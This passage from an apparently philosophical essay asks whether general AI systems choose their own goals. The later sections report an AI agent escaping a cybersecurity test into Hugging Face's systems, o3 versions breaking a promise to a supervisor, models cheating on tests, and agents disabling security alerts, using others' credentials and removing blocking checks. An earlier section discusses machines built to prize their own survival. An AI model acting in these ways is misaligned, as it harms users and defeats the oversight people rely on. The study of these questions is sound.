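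An example from O'Brien shows what these weaker standards may leave out. A cat stalking a pigeon sees a large dog and retreats out of fear. A child reaching for an apple sees her friend frown, thinks that the apple is her friend's and that taking it would be wrong, and decides to leave it. Both adjust to new information, but only the child treats what she has noticed as a reason. A robot that reroutes around a blocked aisle is more like the cat in this respect, however many kinds of obstacle it can handle.

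The step from coherence to ethics is the weakest part of Hooker and Kim's argument. A person who lies for convenience usually relies on other people being honest. Her plan would fail if everyone lied, but it can still make sense because she knows they won't. Hooker and Kim would answer that by deciding to lie, she decides that everyone with the same reason should lie. But she can accept that other people have the same reason without wanting them to act on it. For example, a chess player who sees a chance to take her opponent's queen knows he would have an equally good reason to take hers, but she doesn't want him to do it.

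The conclusion is also hard to accept because it implies that a fraudster who plans a theft for a year is no more performing an action than someone who hiccups. Yet his reasons explain his behaviour very well. Frankfurt objects more generally to basing morality on rationality alone, because people respond differently to wrongdoing than to bad reasoning. They think wrongdoing, unlike a mistake in a proof, reveals something about a person's character.

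Even if the principle were correct, a machine might not act on it. Sripada describes an agent that is rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require. It might conclude by reasoning that it should not deceive others, but this would not affect its behaviour. Totschnig's claim that a general AI would adopt only valid goals has the same gap between understanding and motivation. A machine that can give coherent reasons may be easier to question and correct, but it will not necessarily be ethical.

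### Having something to lose

A machine could give good reasons for everything it did and still have nothing at stake. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have its own overall goal of self-preservation, as living things do. To survive, an animal has to keep its body within certain limits, a process called *homeostasis*. Man and Damasio think feelings express how well this is going and help regulate behaviour.

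They propose machines that work on similar principles, drawing on soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials. Such a machine would have to monitor its own internal state to notice threats. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes feelings as signals that something needs repair, and explains that a machine that senses its own vulnerability should act to reduce threats to its existence.

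The warehouse robot already does a little of this, since it monitors an internal condition, its battery charge, and acts before the charge becomes critically low. But a flat battery does the robot no lasting harm because someone can recharge it, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies.

Charging is also only a subgoal, so if the owner started swapping flat batteries for full ones and no orders were lost, the robot would no longer have a reason to guard its battery. An engineer could prevent this by making a charged battery a final goal, but the robot would still have no more to lose than before.

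Suppose the engineer then stores everything the robot has learned in a memory that a flat battery would erase. Another robot runs the same program in the same kind of body, but its owner keeps a backup of its memory. Neither robot has any information about the backup. Only the first robot is in real danger of losing its skills, yet both process the same information and behave the same way. If caring required real danger, the owner could stop a robot from caring about its battery by storing a copy of its memory in another room, which seems implausible.

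It therefore seems better to separate having something at stake from caring about it. A tree can die in a drought, but it probably doesn't care. A defender of the biological standard could reply that caring requires both being in danger and sensing it. Frankfurt comes close to this view when he suggests, in a passage Rousse quotes in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, that something entirely indifferent to itself may not really be a person. But both robots could have the same sense of danger, so the backup would still be an odd reason to treat them differently.

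In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin argues against the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems can have good or bad feelings. Animals have these feelings about things other than their own survival, such as reproduction. Conscious experience also depends on what happens inside a system, and a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind those feelings. A critic can deny that the same processes would produce feelings in a different material, and there is no agreed test to settle the matter.

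Butlin also describes what a state would need, besides consciousness, to count as a good or bad feeling. It would have to be about something, such as an action or a situation, and lead the system to pursue or avoid that thing, or to learn to do so. It may also have to feed into further processing instead of directly causing an action. He thinks DQN's estimates are more like urges to act than feelings about a situation, because they are the final result of its evaluation. The part of AlphaGo that evaluates possible future positions is a better candidate, because its evaluations affect which moves the program makes.

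By these conditions, a very narrow program might have everything a feeling requires except consciousness. If the program isn't conscious, it is not obvious why broader abilities would make it conscious. A mouse can probably feel pain, although it can do far fewer intellectual tasks than a language model. If AlphaGo feels nothing about a losing position in Go, teaching it chess and draughts would not by itself give it feelings about any of the three games.

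## Whether generality and autonomy come together

AM chose its own research topics although it knew only elementary mathematics. It is harder to picture a system that could do most of the mental work people do but chose no goals. Some researchers want to build such a system. Others argue that broad abilities and goals of one's own tend to occur together.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

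Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thinks an AI with a goal like this would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

He adds some caveats, mostly about very simple systems. Complex motivations take up memory. If the warehouse robot's goal is to have each of 5,000 items in one of 200 places, an ordinary list of those places takes 5,000 bytes, and a controller with 2,000 bytes could not store it. Perhaps a system also has a goal only if that goal is connected to its decisions. A file containing the instruction "treat the night shift fairly" is not a goal of the robot if its planner never reads the file. Finally, an intelligent mind that urgently wants to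 be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The first two caveats rule out a very simple system with a complicated goal, but not a very intelligent system with a simple one. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system whatever goal one likes would be easy. If he is right, a general system could pursue a goal that someone else chose for it. But he is describing agents, so the thesis leaves open whether a general system needs a final goal at all.

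### General intelligence without an agent

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that generality doesn't require autonomy. Drexler expects general intelligence to take the form of *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services.

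Suppose the warehouse's owner wants to start selling frozen food. One service proposes layouts, another estimates their costs, and a third trains a gripper to handle icy boxes. The owner compares the proposals and picks one. Together the services can help with almost any business the owner might think of, but none of them has the goal of expanding the warehouse.

The usual objection is that people will not want to keep making all these decisions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act for themselves will out-compete systems that only advise, because they are faster and more useful. They should also learn better, since they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. This is a good reason to expect people to build agents, but it doesn't show that a generally intelligent system has to be an agent.

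Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more specific proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use the theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. It could also serve as a guardrail for other systems. Suppose the warehouse robot plans to take a corner at full speed. The Scientist AI would only answer the question of how likely the robot is to hit someone. If its answer is 2% and the owner has set the limit at 0.1%, a simple check blocks the plan.

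The paper is a research plan, so it can't settle whether such a system would match an agent of similar size. Both designs would probably also need goals of some kind. A service that plans a wedding has to decide to book the hall before it sends the invitations, and a system that works out a long proof has to decide which step to attempt first. People do many jobs of this sort, so a system that could never choose a subgoal would not be competent at most of what people do. A system that chooses subgoals could still leave the choice of job to someone else. The language models that Kozachek and Srivastava left alone with office records came close to this, since they usually read the files and then set themselves no task.

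### Whether a narrow goal can grow into a broad one

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg define a general agent as one that can act in many different situations. They argue that such an agent needs *productive* desires, which can direct behaviour across a wide range of situations. For example, a rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is lettuce nearby, it produces a desire to eat the lettuce.

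AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, has a much less productive desire. It wants the pieces on its digital board to be in a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches in general, because then it would try to persuade people to play against it. Jebari and Lundborg argue that it can't get from one desire to the other:

1. The world can correct an agent's beliefs. Someone who thinks it is raining can look out of the window.
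2. The world can't correct desires in this way. An agent gets a new desire from a desire it already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire derived from an unproductive one is no more productive than its source. From wanting a winning position, AlphaZero can derive only desires such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3.
4. So a specialised agent will not turn itself into a general one, however good it becomes at its task.

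The third step seems to be the weak one. Jebari and Lundborg define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. Suppose a chess program wanted only a winning position on its board, but knew that it would find better moves if it ran on a faster computer. By their definition, it would want a faster computer, and it might want money to buy one. Money is useful for almost anything, so a narrow desire would have produced a very broad one. If the program also lost track of why it wanted money, as Wang's system NARS can, it would still want money after the game ended.

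AlphaZero will not do this, because it can represent only positions and moves. Its lack of beliefs about the wider world therefore keeps it narrow at least as much as its desire does. Jebari and Lundborg consider a similar objection about an automatic lawnmower that learns that sticks get in its way and decides to remove the tree they fall from. They reply that real machines have much more specific instructions than people imagine. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, turns by a random angle when it bumps into something, and has no desire for a clean room. That is a fair description of many machines, but it doesn't show that a machine with a somewhat broader goal and better information would stay specialised.

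Their account also supports the view that high intelligence and general agency do not always occur together. They regard AlphaZero as superintelligent at its one task, and cats as very general agents that are not superintelligent.

### Whether capable systems must maximise something

Another argument is that competence alone is enough to give a system a goal. Suppose a trader prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. She starts with an apple and pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps she has an apple again and is three pence poorer. An agent can avoid guaranteed losses of this kind by ranking its options consistently, and according to a theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy four consistency conditions behaves as if it maximises expected utility. The argument concludes that highly capable systems will behave like utility maximisers if they will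 not let others exploit them.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects all three premises he finds in this argument.

The first is that violating any of the four conditions exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. Bales finds no such proof for continuity. A robot would violate continuity if it preferred shipping 200 orders safely to any gamble on shipping 300 that carried a risk of injury, however small. This robot would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be odd, but the robot gets some extra safety for its money, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

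According to the second premise, a general AI will avoid being exploitable. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circular preferences as the fruit trader's, and companies survive anyway. A weakness does no harm unless somebody knows about it and can exploit it, and a swindler can always lie instead. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation. Calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world is beyond any practical computer, and the effort might be better spent on, for instance, learning about the stock market.

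The third premise is that learning that an AI maximises expected utility would be informative. But we can't predict anything from this without also assuming something about what the AI is likely to value. Even the fruit trader can count as a maximiser, if she values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third.

Bales does not rule out a weaker version of the argument, in which pressure to be competent may push systems towards approximate consistency, especially when others are likely to take advantage of them. But even the original argument would not show that capable systems choose their goals. The fruit trader's problem disappears if somebody gives her a consistent list of preferences, and the robot's owner could write one for the robot.

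### What varied training favours

A link between breadth and goals might still come from how developers train general systems. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes AI companies' main bet as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during such training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more variety favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

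A related toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how this could happen. It assumes that on each attempt a model either reasons about what will earn reward or relies on skills specific to that environment. Its average reward is then

average reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the share of attempts on which it reasons about reward, S is its average reward on those attempts, and L is its average on the others.

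Suppose p, the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, starts at 1%, and the model makes 10,000 attempts. In a single environment, the local skill gets 9,900 practice attempts and reasoning about reward gets 100. If the same attempts are spread over 1,000 environments and local skills don't transfer between them, each local skill gets only about ten. Reasoning about reward still gets 100 if its lessons carry over between environments. Under these assumptions, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the environments must be for it to prevail over the local skills.

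The result depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt falls into one of two kinds. A model can also earn high reward without reasoning about reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation.

Training can make a trait more common even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 40 of 100 attempts, and succeeds in 30 of those 40 but only 30 of the other 60. If training just copied the successful attempts, half of the new attempts would mention the grader, up from 40%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern in a simulation with a small table of possible actions. Traits that didn't affect the reward became more common if they were correlated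 with it and rarer if they were negatively correlated with it. A trait that appeared in none of the actions could not spread.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the effect in a real model, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

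| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's behaviour depended far more on what it thought would earn reward. The study followed one run and did not vary the number of environments, so it doesn't directly test the prediction about variety. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same trend in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it.

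TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers had rates above 10%. A low rate is welcome, but it can't rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model also has a reason not to cheat if it expects the grader to punish cheating.

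A desire to please the grader would be highly productive in Jebari and Lundborg's sense, since it applies to any graded task. They allow that an outside process such as natural selection can produce such desires, and varied training is a similar process, though people direct it. But a model that acquires the desire has not chosen it. The desire may not even be a final goal, because a model could please its grader to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two cases. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* also cautions that such a motivation doesn't imply a coherent long-term goal. The evidence suggests that a common way of making models general can also give them a broad motive nobody intended, though a system made general in another way might not have one.

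### Scales that keep them apart

The scheme from Morris and colleagues that rates AI by breadth and skill has a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and the system share the work:

| Level of autonomy | Who does what | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1, tool | a person controls the task and automates small parts of it | checking grammar |
| 2, consultant | the AI does substantial work when a person asks | summarising documents |
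| 3, collaborator | the two work as equals and coordinate their goals | training with a chess program |
| 4, expert | the AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | advancing science with a protein-folding system |
| 5, agent | the AI is fully autonomous | a personal assistant that works by itself |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still prefer a lower one, for example by using the best model in the world to check grammar. A narrow system can reach level 4, as the protein-folding example shows. Even at level 5, a personal assistant works for the person it assists, so the scale measures how independently a system works, not whether it picks its own final goal.

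Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction, and *efficacy* is the power to affect the environment. *Goal complexity* covers how complicated a goal the system can form or pursue, for instance by breaking it into parts, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do well. They did not rate the four systems below, but their definitions give roughly these results:

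| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | low: runs unattended but makes one kind of decision | low: heats a room | very low: one target | very low |
| AM | medium: picked its own tasks for about an hour | very low: printed its results | medium: split an open-ended aim into hundreds of tasks | low: elementary mathematics |
| Mars rover with AEGIS | medium: picks rocks between commands from Earth | medium: drives and fires a laser | low: finds the rock with the best score | low: a few tasks on one planet |
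| Language-model agent of 2026 | high: can work for hours on an assigned task | medium to high, depending on its tools and permissions | high: plans and revises long projects | high |

AM rates higher than the rover on goal complexity, although it could only print. Developers can change one of the language-model agent's ratings without changing the others. For example, removing its internet access and its ability to run code would sharply reduce its efficacy but not its knowledge. People may often treat the four properties as one because this agent rates high on nearly all of them. The four scales don't show who chose the final goal.

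### How the law defines an AI system

Lawmakers have had to decide whether a system counts as AI only if people set its objectives. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives".

Stuart Russell, Karine Perset and Marko Grobelnik explained the change for the OECD. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly, and implicit if it underlies rules that people wrote or if the system can learn new objectives. A self-driving car that obeys traffic rules serves the objective of protecting lives without representing it. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from people's ratings of its answers. The new wording therefore covers goals that nobody wrote down, but it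 doesn't require a system to choose its goals.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same definition. It covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory text explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The Act covers generality separately, in its rules for general-purpose models, which must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. When the European Commission decides whether such a model poses a systemic risk, it can consider the model's level of autonomy, among other factors.

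In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition. They exclude some simple programs, including those based on "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with hand-written rules, without learning from data. Yet that program has a goal by most of the tests philosophers and computer scientists have proposed. An image classifier that learned to label pandas falls within the definition, although it pursues no goal. AM is hard to place because the guidelines exclude classical heuristics but include systems that reason from knowledge experts have encoded.

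The legal definition depends mainly on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs or only follows rules that people wrote for every step. That makes sense for a law about products, since inference can make behaviour harder for a buyer or a regulator to check, but a program's legal status is therefore not evidence that it chooses goals.

### Competence, reach and risk

A system can do harm without choosing its own goals. A thermostat in direct sunlight will overcool an office, which wastes electricity. The same mistake in a vaccine storage room could freeze the vaccines. The program and its goal are the same in both places, but the harm differs because of what the thermostat controls.

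More capable systems can do more damage with a goal that someone gave them. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, stresses that the models involved had not developed a political agenda of their own. The test was of their hacking abilities, and OpenAI had relaxed some of their usual restrictions for it.

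An agent can act against its user's wishes simply because it misunderstood an instruction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. In audits designed to provoke misbehaviour, agents used other people's credentials to finish their tasks and removed checks that were blocking their progress. These were subgoals of assigned work, and limiting an agent's permissions would guard against them regardless of who had set the task.

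Who set the goal still matters, because a person who gives a system a goal can usually take it back. The warehouse's owner, for example, can cancel an order for a kettle. A goal acquired in training is harder to remove, since no instruction contains it. It is also harder to notice, because a model whose goal is its grader's approval behaves just like one whose goal is to help its user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.
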